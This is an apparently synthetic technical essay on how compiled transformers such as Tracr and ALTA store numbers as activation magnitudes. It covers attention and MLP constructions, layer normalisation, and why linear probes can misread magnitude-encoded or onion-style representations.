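# Compiled transformers with numbers stored as activation magnitudes: a test of interpretability methods

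## Transformers, the RASP language and why interpretability needs known answers

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes for each input). Their explanations are hard to check because nobody wrote down the network's algorithm. To get a network with a known algorithm, researchers can write a short program and use a compiler to translate it into the weights of a transformer, instead of training one on data. They then know in advance which variables this compiled transformer computes and where. Google DeepMind released one such compiler, Tracr, in 2023. Some variables in a Tracr model are categories and others are numbers. A number is stored as the size of an activation, so doubling the number doubles the activation.

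### Explanations with nothing to check them against

People who train a network choose its architecture, its data and the quantity to minimise, but an optimisation process sets the weights, and no record exists of what they do. So when a researcher uses an interpretability method and concludes that some component detects names, there is no known answer to check that conclusion against. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) blamed this lack of "ground truth" for holding back the development of interpretability techniques in *Tracr*, the paper that introduced the compiler. This is still a problem. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) point out in *Sparse Transformer* that when a method splits activations into features, nobody can tell whether those features are real units of the computation or artefacts of the method.

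Researchers can test an explanation of a network by altering activations and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Such tests rule out many wrong explanations but don't always leave exactly one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can fit several sets of network parts, and one set of parts can fit several algorithms.

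Researchers working on image classifiers faced this problem earlier and used the training data to create a known answer. According to Lindner and colleagues, Yang and Kim (2019) and Adebayo and colleagues (2020) made the backgrounds of images correlate with the labels, and Zhou and colleagues (2022) reassigned labels to similar effect. If a certain background goes with a certain label throughout the training set, a network can learn to rely on the background, and a method for identifying which pixels mattered should then highlight it. But the known answer covers only that one dependence. How the network detects the background and what it does with the rest of the image remain unknown. These studies also used convolutional networks, an architecture for images, rather than transformers.

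*Pando* (2026) similarly tests interpretability methods on models whose behaviour follows a known decision tree. The models' training includes faithful explanations of that behaviour, unfaithful ones or none. Each method's score is based on how much it improves predictions of the model's behaviour on new inputs, compared with methods that see only inputs and outputs. The decision tree specifies the behaviour exactly, which the image studies could not do, but it does not show how the network computes that behaviour.

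### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. That vector is the residual stream. It starts out as an encoding of the token and its position, and every later component reads from it and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, one layer comes down to two additions:

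*h′ = h + Attn(h)*, followed by *h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)*

The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the input encoding and all earlier contributions, so it is reasonable to ask which component wrote a given variable.

*Attn* stands for the attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vector at every position. Softmax turns these dot products into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the positions' value vectors and adds a linear function of the average to the stream.

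The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It computes *W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂*, where the *W*s and *b*s are weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. In the original design, σ replaces negative numbers with zero.

Most trained transformers also rescale the stream before a component reads it, a step called layer normalisation. Barez and colleagues leave it out of their notation, reasoning that for a fixed input it mostly amounts to multiplying by a single number. That multiplication matters more when the size of an activation carries the information. Tracr's models have no layer normalisation, so this problem does not arise in them.

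### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, turned this picture into a programming language called RASP, for Restricted Access Sequence Processing. The language offers only operations that have a counterpart in a transformer. For instance, it has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

RASP's variables are sequences with one entry per token position. A program starts with *tokens*, which holds the input, and *indices*, which holds 0, 1, 2 and so on. Elementwise operations build a new sequence position by position, as an MLP layer does. To combine different positions, a program has to use *select* and *aggregate*, which together correspond to an attention head. *Select* compares every position with every other using a condition such as "equal" or "less than or equal", and returns a table of true and false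 values. *Aggregate* takes that table and a sequence of numbers, and returns, for each position, the average of the numbers that the table selects.

The main example in the work on Tracr is a three-line program, frac_prevs, which computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
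```

On the input "xacx" it gives:

| Index | Token | is_x | Indices that prevs selects | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the program averages 1, 0, 0 and 1. The first line of code needs an MLP layer, and the other two together need one attention head after it. Weiss and colleagues wrote the original version as a building block for checking brackets. The check subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones, and a negative result at any position means that a closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match it.

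A RASP program determines the order of the operations and how many layers and heads are enough, but not how a network should represent a value such as 1/3. Weiss and colleagues assumed that every value has some underlying numerical representation, and they did not derive actual weights. A compiler that produces weights has to specify that representation.

### The tools

A *linear probe* is the simplest interpretability tool that compiled models can test. Researchers record activations on many inputs, label each activation with the value of some variable, and fit a linear function from activation to label, using regression for numbers and a classifier for categories. High accuracy shows that the variable can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

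*Patching* tests whether the network uses the information in an activation. Researchers run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and measure how the output changes. If an activation holds a certain variable, the swap should change the output just as changing that variable in the algorithm would. Researchers call patching an interchange intervention when they use it to check this.

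Researchers use *ablation* to try to remove a component's effect. They replace its activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input. The last option is the same as patching. The three options can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

A *circuit* is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. Its nodes may be whole attention heads and MLP layers or smaller units. A common way to find a circuit is to patch connections one at a time and discard those that make little difference to the output.

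In a space of *d* dimensions, at most *d* directions can be perpendicular to one another. The *superposition* hypothesis holds that networks store more than *d* variables by using directions that overlap. Barez and colleagues note that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network meant to undo superposition. It learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. The standard version is trained to minimize the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input.

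### Three things that ground truth can mean

These tools produce three kinds of claims about a network. The first is about which algorithm the network runs. In frac_prevs, the algorithm marks each x, then averages the marks so far. The second is about which component computes each variable. Here, an MLP layer computes is_x and an attention head computes the fraction. The third is about encoding, meaning which directions in the residual stream hold each variable and in what form. For a freshly compiled model, the algorithm, components and encoding are all known.

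The distinction between component and encoding resembles an older one between levels of description, which the cognitive scientist David Marr proposed in 1982. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) built a compiler from symbolic programs to a modified transformer and organised it by Marr's levels. The functional level covers which outputs go with which inputs, the algorithmic level covers the procedure, and the implementation level covers the numbers that realise it. Component and encoding both belong to the implementation level, but separating them is useful for compiled models because a network can change how it stores a variable while keeping it in the same component.

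A model's correct outputs don't establish which algorithm it uses. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer to reverse a sequence, using only the correct outputs as targets, and the best of four reached 99.99% accuracy. Its second-layer head attended just as the RASP program would, but its first-layer head favoured the last position, where the program spreads attention evenly over all positions to compute the sequence's length. The trained head apparently computed the length another way, though the evidence is a visual comparison of attention patterns.

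Sun and Toneva made the same point on purpose. They hand-coded six RASP algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. From each algorithm they generated 100 more networks, with various architectures and weights, under a constraint meant to preserve the algorithm. All 600 networks score above 96%, so it would be hard to tell the six groups apart by their behaviour, and comparing weights would show a hundred different networks inside each group.

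A model can change how it encodes a variable while still behaving almost the same. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting model into fewer dimensions, it still sorted almost perfectly but seemed to encode one variable as a number instead of a category, so the compiler's label for that variable no longer matched its encoding.

Researchers can also know the units of a computation without knowing the algorithm. Korznikov and colleagues trained a small language model on children's stories and let only eight neurons fire at a time in each MLP layer. They know by construction exactly which vectors each of those layers adds together, but they still have to find out, one prompt at a time, how the model uses those vectors to continue a story.

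A tool can therefore misidentify a network's encoding even when it identifies the algorithm correctly, and this error won't affect its score on a benchmark that tests only the algorithm.

### The number 3, written two ways

Suppose a variable can take the values 0 to 4 and is currently 3. A one-hot encoding, which Tracr calls categorical, has one direction for each possible value and puts a 1 on the current value's direction, giving (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). A magnitude encoding, which Tracr calls numerical, has one direction for the whole variable and stores the value as the activation along it, giving (3). If the value rises to 4, the 1 moves to a different direction in the one-hot encoding, while the magnitude encoding keeps the same direction and its activation increases from 3 to 4.

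A linear probe can read the number in the second form by reading off one coordinate, as long as the variable has its direction to itself. The one-hot form is no easier to read, since a probe with the weights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 also returns 3. The linear representation hypothesis, a standard assumption of the field, holds that a direction in activation space can represent a concept, and Barez and colleagues add that the projection of an activation onto that direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. The magnitude encoding fits this hypothesis very well because the projection is the variable's value.

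Numbers stored as magnitudes cause difficulty for tools that treat a direction as either present or absent. One example is AutoInterp, which Korznikov and colleagues use to score how interpretable a neuron is. A language model describes the contexts in which the neuron fires most strongly, then uses only that description to sort twenty new contexts into ten where the neuron is active and ten where it is silent. This distinction captures all the information in one direction of a one-hot code. But if the neuron stores a number as its magnitude, "active" could mean 1, 2, 3 or 4, and "silent" means that the stored value is 0.

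Even without running the test on frac_prevs, we can see that an incomplete description could get a perfect score. The output of frac_prevs is above zero exactly when at least one "x" has appeared so far, so the description "an x has appeared by now" would sort all twenty contexts correctly while omitting that the direction holds a fraction.

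## How a compiler writes a number into transformer weights

Tracr calculates every weight from the program, so we can follow a number such as 1/3 from the line of code that defines it to the matrix entries that produce it.

### Six steps from program to weights

Tracr accepts a slightly stricter form of RASP than the one Weiss and colleagues defined. The programmer labels each variable as categorical (the default) or numerical. Every input must start with a beginning-of-sequence token, "bos", and a program can't freely join two selectors with "and" or "or". Tracr can still compile a program for every task in the original RASP paper, although Lindner and colleagues had to modify a few of the programs.

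The compiler goes through six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node per operation. In frac_prevs, *tokens* feeds is_x, *indices* feeds the selector prevs, and is_x and prevs together feed frac_prevs.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. A one-hot encoding needs this list, since every value gets its own direction.
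3. It translates each node separately into an MLP block or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed blocks.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, based on the longest path from the input to each node and a few rules of thumb for running blocks side by side. The resulting order is always correct, but the model may have more layers than it needs.
5. It builds the residual stream by giving every variable its own dimensions.
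6. It fills in the weight matrices. Up to this point Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension has a label such as "is_x". The last step merges blocks that share a layer and splits each head into the usual query, key, value and output matrices.

### A separate direction for every variable

In step 5, the compiler assigns each variable a subspace at right angles to all the others and reserves it in every layer. This wastes dimensions, because a variable that matters in only one layer still occupies its subspace in all of them. Lindner and colleagues expect that real models reuse dimensions instead.

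Numbers stored as magnitudes depend on this orthogonality even more than categories do, although Sun and Toneva, who compile their programs with the same procedure, attribute it to RASP's use of categories and true-or-false selectors. Suppose the direction for frac_prevs overlapped slightly with the direction for another variable, so that a component reading frac_prevs also picked up a tenth of the other variable's value. Whenever the other variable was 1, a fraction of 0.5 would read as 0.6. The value alone would not reveal the error, because 0.6 is also the correct fraction when three of the first five tokens are "x". In a one-hot code, the same overlap would turn 0 into 0.1 and 1 into 1.1, and a cutoff at 0.5 would correct both.

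The magnitude encoding needs only one direction to store a number. With inputs of up to ten tokens, for example, frac_prevs can take 33 different values, from 0 through 1/10 and 1/9 up to 1, and a one-hot code would need a separate direction for each.

### frac_prevs, layer by layer

The compiled frac_prevs model has 14 residual dimensions. Twelve hold the input: one-hot codes for the token and its position, plus a dimension called *one* that is always 1. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs, and the model stores each as a magnitude.

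Tracr's transformers always start with an attention layer and alternate from there, so this model has four layers even though the program needs only two. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. Here is what the other two write on the input "bos x a c x":

| Token | Input dimensions equal to 1 | is_x, from the first MLP | frac_prevs, from the second attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
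| bos | tokens:bos, one | 0 | 0 |
| x | tokens:x, indices:0, one | 1 | 1 |
| a | tokens:a, indices:1, one | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | tokens:c, indices:2, one | 0 | 1/3 |
| x | tokens:x, indices:3, one | 1 | 1/2 |

The one-hot code for the token already has a dimension that is 1 exactly when the token is "x", so the MLP only has to copy it to the is_x direction. Since is_x is always 0 or 1, it looks just like one direction of a one-hot code, and only its label identifies it as a number. The variable frac_prevs is the first whose size carries more information than a 0 or 1.

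Tracr gives the attention head a score for every pair of positions. It writes the selector's true and false values as 1 and 0, gives "bos" a score of 1/2, and multiplies everything by 100. At the token "c", the selector picks indices 0, 1 and 2, so the scores are 100 for "x", "a" and "c", 0 for the final "x", and 50 for "bos". Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives the three selected positions a weight of 1/3 each, with an error smaller than 10⁻²². The head averages is_x with these weights and writes the result, (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, to the frac_prevs direction.

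The "bos" token gives a head somewhere to put its attention when a RASP selector selects nothing, since softmax weights must add up to 1. In that case every score is 0 except the 50 for "bos", so the head puts all its weight there and the average comes out as 0. Lindner and colleagues mention that heads in trained models sometimes use the first token in a similar way.

Tracr can also compile models with causal attention, in which heads can't attend to later positions. Most language models work this way. In these models, frac_prevs doesn't need to build the prevs selector, because the architecture already excludes later tokens.

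### Averaging numbers and comparing them

Lindner and colleagues call averaging "natural for numerical encodings but not categorical ones". If a head attends equally to two positions holding the values 1 and 3, and the values are stored as magnitudes, their average is the magnitude 2, as it should be. If the values are stored as one-hot codes for 0 to 4, the average is (0, ½, 0, ½, 0), which differs from the code for 2, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

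A linear function with weights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 can still recover the answer, 2, from the averaged code, and the vector also shows which values were averaged. But a later component that needs a one-hot code receives two half-active entries, and the entry for 2 is inactive. Tracr therefore allows a head to carry one-hot values only if it attends to one position at a time. The compiler can't always detect violations, so a program that breaks this rule may compile without an error and then give wrong outputs.

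Tracr averages a numerical variable only if its values are 0 and 1, so every average in a Tracr model is a fraction of positions at which some condition holds, as in frac_prevs.

Such a fraction is correct only if all the selected positions get equal weight, which is why Tracr restricts "and" and "or". If we built "A or B" by adding the scores of two selectors, positions that satisfy both would score 2 and positions that satisfy only one would score 1. After the multiplication by 100, softmax would give almost all the weight to the positions that satisfy both, and the head would average over the wrong set. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other attention matrix solves this in general when the two selectors use separate variables. A programmer can get around this by first having an MLP build a variable for every pair of values, but the number of dimensions then grows as the product of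 the two value counts.

Unlike averaging, deciding where to attend doesn't work with magnitudes. Tracr requires one-hot queries and keys. Lindner and colleagues state this without giving a reason, but we can work one out from the formula for attention scores. For a query vector *q* and a key vector *k*, the score is *qᵀWk*, where *W* is a matrix of weights. If *q* is the one-hot code for value *a* and *k* is the code for value *b*, the score is the entry of *W* in row *a* and column *b*. The compiler can set each entry separately, so it can reproduce any true-or-false table.

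If *a* and *b* are magnitudes, with one dimension each and a constant, the most general score is

*αab + βa + γb + δ*

For a given query *a*, this score is linear in *b*. It is always highest at the largest or smallest key, so a head can't use it to find the position holding 3 among positions holding 1 to 5. A head can't use it for a condition such as "less than or equal" either, because all the selected keys would need the same score to get equal weights, and a linear score is constant only if it doesn't depend on *b*. An extra dimension holding *b*² would help a head find the key equal to the query, since 2*ab* − *b*² is highest at *b* = *a*, but Tracr has no such construction.

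A Tracr model can compute a number such as 1/3 and output it as a magnitude, but it has to convert the number to a one-hot code before moving it to another position or using it to determine where to attend.

### Arithmetic in buckets

The conversion takes place in an MLP, as does almost all other arithmetic. Step 2 gave Tracr a list of the values the input can take. Tracr divides the number line into buckets, one around each listed value. The MLP's first layer determines which bucket the input falls into, and the second layer returns the output for that bucket.

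For example, squaring with the possible inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 has bucket boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The output starts at 0 and rises by 1 at the first boundary, 3 at the second and 5 at the third. An input of 2 is above the first two boundaries, so the output is 1 + 3 = 4.

Two neurons are enough to build each rise. If ReLU(*z*) is *z* for positive *z* and 0 otherwise, then

ReLU(*L*(*x* − *t*) + 1) − ReLU(*L*(*x* − *t*))

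is 0 when *x* is below *t* − 1/*L*, and 1 when *x* is above *t*. A larger *L* makes the rise steeper.

The result is a step function that is exact only at the listed values. An input of 2.3 gives 4, although 2.3² is 5.29. This rounding removes small errors, which is useful in a compiled model, but it also means that the rest of the network receives the same number for a range of activations.

The method relies on a complete list of possible values. Lindner and colleagues describe the list as containing every value that can occur, and possibly some that can't, but the released compiler omits some averages. When it averages 0s and 1s over at most three positions, it lists 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 but leaves out 2/3, which is what frac_prevs returns at the last token of "xxa". The omission does no harm in frac_prevs because no later component uses the result. In a longer program, an MLP that received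 2/3 would have no bucket for it and would treat it as a neighbouring value.

Linear combinations are the exception, because an MLP can add and subtract magnitudes exactly. Another of Lindner and colleagues' programs, pair_balance, computes the fractions of opening and closing brackets in parallel, each in the same way as frac_prevs, and the last MLP subtracts one from the other. The compiled model has no more layers than the one for frac_prevs, because it does the subtraction in an MLP that does nothing in the frac_prevs model.

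For any other function of two variables, such as a product, Tracr requires one-hot inputs. The MLP then acts as a lookup table with one hidden neuron for each pair of values, and each neuron fires only if both of its values are present. Two variables with ten values each need 100 neurons.

### Counting with selector_width

RASP's selector_width operation returns the number of positions a selector picks out. An attention head can't output this number directly because it averages over the selected positions, and averaging the same value over three positions gives the same result as averaging it over thirty.

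Tracr gets around this with the "bos" token. It raises the score of "bos" from 50 to 100, so that the head always attends to "bos" as well as to the *w* selected positions, with equal weight on each. The head then averages a variable that is 1 at "bos" and 0 everywhere else. There are 1 + *w* positions in the average and one of them contributes a 1, so the result is

*x* = 1/(1 + *w*)

The next MLP recovers the count as *w* = 1/*x* − 1. It uses buckets again, one for each possible count, and erases what the head wrote at the "bos" position.

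Lindner and colleagues use this in a program that sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, selector_width counts how many are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list. The next attention head has to compare this count with *indices* to move each number to its place, so the MLP converts the count to a one-hot code. The count is therefore a magnitude first, even though the programmer has labelled every variable as categorical. That magnitude keeps its own direction in the residual stream, like every other variable, so from then on the stream contains the count twice, as 1/(1 + *w*) along one direction and as a one-hot code in a separate subspace.

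The detour through 1/(1 + *w*) squeezes large counts together. The difference between one count and the next is

1/(1 + *w*) − 1/(2 + *w*) = 1/((1 + *w*)(2 + *w*))

| Count *w* | Stored value *x* | Difference from the next count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.0091 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

If the head could write *w* itself, the difference would be 1 in every row.

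In an unmodified model this causes little trouble, because ordinary rounding errors are much smaller than these differences. But if something else changes the activation slightly, the same size of error can be harmless on short inputs and change the answer on long ones. For example, adding 0.01 to *x* when the count is 3 gives 0.26, which is still in the bucket for 3. When the count is 9, adding 0.01 gives 0.11, which is in the bucket for 8, and subtracting 0.01 makes the MLP return 10.

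The MLP also needs larger weights as counts grow, because its output has to change more steeply with its input. Between the stored values for 3 and 4, the output has to change by 1 while the input changes by 0.05, a slope of 20. Between 9 and 10, the slope is 110. Very large weights can cause numerical errors of their own.

The fractions in frac_prevs get crowded in the same way. At any one position they are evenly spaced, for example in steps of 1/10 at the tenth token. But a component that reads the fraction without the position must distinguish 1/9 from 1/10, which differ by only 0.011.

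### Layer normalisation

Tracr's lack of layer normalisation matters when numbers are stored as magnitudes. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates in a position's vector from each coordinate, then divides by their standard deviation, and both quantities depend on everything else in the vector. Trained models then scale and shift each coordinate by constants that are the same for every input.

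We can calculate what would happen to frac_prevs if a layer normalisation came right after the second attention layer:

| Token | frac_prevs | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1.34 |
| a | 1/2 | 0.61 |
| c | 1/3 | 0.23 |
| x | 1/2 | 0.40 |

The fraction is 1/2 at both the "a" and the final "x", but it comes out as 0.61 at the "a" and 0.40 at the "x". The only relevant difference between the two vectors is that is_x is 0 at "a" and 1 at "x", which changes both the mean and the standard deviation. A linear probe or an MLP that reads only this coordinate would get different numbers for the same fraction.

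One-hot codes are much more robust. Subtracting the same amount from every coordinate and dividing by the same positive number doesn't change which coordinate is largest, so the active value can still be identified.

The fraction can also be recovered. The constant dimension *one* and any dimension that is 0 at the position go through the same normalisation, so they give the normalised values of 1 and 0. Subtracting the normalised 0 from the normalised frac_prevs, then dividing by the difference between the normalised 1 and 0, gives 1/2 in both places. But no linear function can do this division.

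Layer normalisation may be less of a problem in some trained models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses a condition under which linear functions can replace all of a model's layer normalisations and be absorbed into the attention weights. A linear function applies the same transformation to every vector, so if the condition holds, equal numbers won't become unequal merely because their vectors have different means and standard deviations.

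### The same choice in ALTA

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a second compiler, which handles numbers much as Tracr does. Its language supports loops, which RASP lacks, and the compiled transformers apply the same layer repeatedly. ALTA encodes categories as one-hot vectors and a number as the activation along a single dimension. It also has variables that hold sets, with a 1 on the direction of each member. As in Tracr, attention heads can average numbers but can't use them as queries or keys, and the transformers have no layer normalisation.

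ALTA requires the programmer to declare the buckets for each numerical variable, and the MLP rounds every value to the closest one. If a programmer declared the buckets 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for frac_prevs, the MLP would treat 1/3 as 0.25. Each MLP has four layers. The first two convert numbers and sets to one-hot codes, and the last two apply the program's rules to those codes.

An ALTA program also has to return a category. Tracr's frac_prevs model outputs 1/3 as a number, but an ALTA version could only output the bucket that 1/3 falls into. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that ALTA has limited support for numerical computation.

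Because ALTA repeats its layers, its MLP clears each head's output before the next pass. Every component adds to the residual stream, so a head that computed the fraction again on the second pass would otherwise add another 1/3 to the 1/3 already there. Tracr doesn't need to clear outputs because each variable has its own component, which writes it once.

Both compilers represent a number as a magnitude in the residual stream, but as a category inside most MLPs, which distinguish only a fixed list of values. Describing such a model as "storing a number along a direction" is correct for the stream but leaves out this categorical computation.

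### How far the models resemble trained ones

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that Tracr's models differ from trained transformers. A RASP program maps each input to one output, while a language model produces a probability for every next token. Circuits in language models often contain components that make certain tokens somewhat more or less likely, and RASP can't express this. RASP attention also either selects a position or ignores it, while trained heads can weight positions unevenly. When they do, the average they write no longer corresponds to a simple fraction.

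Tracr also makes its models unrealistically easy to interpret by placing each variable on the coordinate axes. The fraction is a single entry of the residual stream vector, so anyone who prints the vector can find it. An interpretability method that examines one coordinate at a time would also find it, without having to search for a direction. To prevent this, Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match, which spreads each variable over many coordinates without changing the computation. They consider compressing the stream into fewer dimensions a more thorough remedy, and they tried it on two models.

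Because of such differences, they advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". A method that can't find a number stored on its own axis in a model without noise probably won't find one in a language model. But they also point out that some methods might rely on features of trained models that compiled ones lack. Such a method could fail the test and still be useful, so a failure on frac_prevs needs an explanation before it counts against the method.

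## Linear probes on a number stored as a magnitude

Researchers often train a linear probe at every layer and treat its accuracy as a measure of how well the network represents a variable there. Lindner and colleagues proposed testing linear probes on compiled models. Nobody seems to have published such a test for numbers stored as magnitudes, but we can derive much of the result from the known weights.

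The closest published work, *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025), decodes one-hot variables. It trains the language model GPT-2-large so that a linear map turns its residual stream into that of a compiled model, then decodes each variable by picking the largest entry among that variable's dimensions. A magnitude has only one dimension, so this method always gives the same answer for it. The paper's example, a bracket checker, seems to show this. The compiled program counts each kind of bracket with selector_width, so its stream holds every count both as a one-hot code and as the magnitude 1/(1 + *w*). When the first "(" arrives, the decoded one-hot count rises from 0 to 1. The magnitude should fall from 1 to 1/2, but the paper's table shows it as "True" at every token.

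### Regression, yes/no probes and multi-class probes

Suppose a variable *v* takes the values 0 to 4 equally often, and a network stores it as the activation along one direction. If nothing else in the activation carries information about *v*, every linear probe for it has the form *av* + *b*, where training sets *a* and *b*.

A regression probe recovers the number exactly, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its R² (the share of the label's variance it explains) is 1.

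A yes/no probe for "*v* equals 2" fails because it answers yes when *av* + *b* is positive, and this expression changes sign at most once as *v* grows. The probe can accept everything above or below some threshold, but it can't accept 2 while rejecting both 1 and 3. Its accuracy is at most 80%, which it can reach by always answering no. Probes for 1 and 3 also reach at most 80%, while 0 and 4 are at the ends of the range, so a threshold separates each of them perfectly from the other values. A researcher who trained all five probes would get accuracies of 100, 80, 80, 80 and 100%, and might conclude that the network represents only 0 and 4.

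The failure is easier to see with balanced data. If half the examples have *v* = 2 and the other values are equally common in the rest, *v* averages 2 in both groups. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a yes/no probe, then sets *a* to zero and does no better than chance.

A multi-class probe, which computes one score per possible value and picks the highest, succeeds. Let the score for value *k* be

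*kv* − *k*²/2

This equals −(*v* − *k*)²/2 plus *v*²/2. The second term is the same for every *k*, so the *k* nearest to *v* always has the highest score.

| Value *k* | Score | Score when *v* = 2 | Score when *v* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | *v* − 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2*v* − 2 | **2** | 4 |
| 3 | 3*v* − 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| 4 | 4*v* − 8 | 0 | 4 |

The score for 2 is higher than the score for 1 when *v* is above 1.5, and higher than the score for 3 when *v* is below 2.5. The multi-class probe therefore has a threshold on each side of 2, while the yes/no probe has only one threshold.

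This solution needs the constant term −*k*²/2, and some probes don't have one. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), a study of language models that reason without writing out their steps, each probe is a linear classifier with no constant. Such a probe would predict the same class for every positive *v* if its only input were the magnitude, because the class with the largest weight would always score highest. A test on a Tracr model would miss this weakness, since the dimension *one* is always 1 and the probe could use it as the constant.

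Closely spaced values are harder for the multi-class probe to separate. The correct value's score exceeds its neighbour's by half the squared distance between the two values. This margin is 1/2 for consecutive whole numbers, but only 1/16,200 for 1/9 and 1/10, two possible values of frac_prevs. The probe would need weights 8,100 times as large to separate the fractions by the same margin. A penalty on large weights, which is common in probe training, could therefore make the probe misclassify them even though the network stores both exactly. A regression probe could still read either value with a weight of 1.

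### Numbers stored in other units

Linear regression is exact only when the label uses the same units as the activation. In Tracr's sorting program, an attention head first writes a count *w* as 1/(1 + *w*). If the program sorts five numbers, the counts are 0 to 4, and the best straight line from the stored value to the count has an R² of 0.81. The line predicts about 1.8 for a count of 1. After the next MLP adds the count's one-hot code, a linear probe recovers the count exactly, and R² rises to 1. The head's output had already determined the count, so this rise doesn't mean that the MLP supplied missing information.

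A high R² also doesn't show that the number is stored on a linear scale. If a network stored the numbers 10 to 20 as logarithms, a linear probe for the numbers themselves would have an R² of 0.99. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) uses this to reconcile the finding that language models represent numbers logarithmically with the finding that linear probes can read the numbers. In its measurements, the logarithm explained 55–63% of the variation in distances between number representations, and the number of digits explained 8–15%. The paper also discusses evidence from Levy and Geva (2025) that language models encode each decimal digit separately on a circle. So a successful regression probe on a trained model is weak evidence that the model has a direction like the one for frac_prevs.

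### Several tokens on the same directions

A linear probe can also miss information that a network demonstrably uses. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores everything it retains in a single vector, its state. After reading the sequence, the network has to reproduce it from that state, receiving each token it outputs as its next input. Networks of every size tested reached 95% to 100% accuracy.

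The researchers first used an optimiser to search for a separate subspace for each position. They patched the part of the state assigned to one position and checked whether only that token changed in the output. This worked in large networks but not in small ones. A version with a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens also failed in small networks.

In the small networks, however, the gates that let new input into the state closed gradually over the sequence. This suggested that each token has one direction, and that the token's position determines how strongly the network adds that direction to the state. The researchers called this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. To test it, they learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position. They then replaced one token with another in the state by subtracting the old token's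 vector and adding the new token's, both multiplied by the scale for that position.

| Size of state | Separate subspaces | Subspaces for pairs | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The percentages give how often each edit produced the intended sequence. The onion edit also works in the largest networks, which do have separate subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. The evidence for the small networks is stronger because the alternatives fail there. Fixing the parameters that adapt the scale to the position also reduced the onion edit's accuracy to 21%.

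A toy model by Csordás and colleagues illustrates the scheme by adding the first token at scale 1, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.16 and so on. The sequence "a b a" gives 1.16 along the direction for "a" and 0.4 along the direction for "b". The model outputs the token with the larger value, "a", and subtracts it at scale 1, which leaves 0.16 for "a" and 0.4 for "b". Now "b" is larger, so the model outputs it and subtracts it at scale 0.4, which leaves only the last "a". This always works because the later scales add up to less than the current one.

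A yes/no probe for "the second token is a" could read the direction for "a". In three-token sequences, the answer is yes when the value along that direction is 0.4, 0.56, 1.4 or 1.56, and no when it is 0, 0.16, 1 or 1.16. The yes and no values alternate in pairs, so one threshold can't separate them, just as one threshold can't pick out the value 2 among 0 to 4.

The linear and MLP probes that the researchers trained on the real networks also failed. With a state of size 64, they reached 1% and 4% accuracy on the whole sequence. A third probe, designed to find one token, subtract it at its scale and repeat, reached 97%. A researcher who had used only the first two would have concluded that the state barely represents the sequence, although the network can reproduce it almost perfectly.

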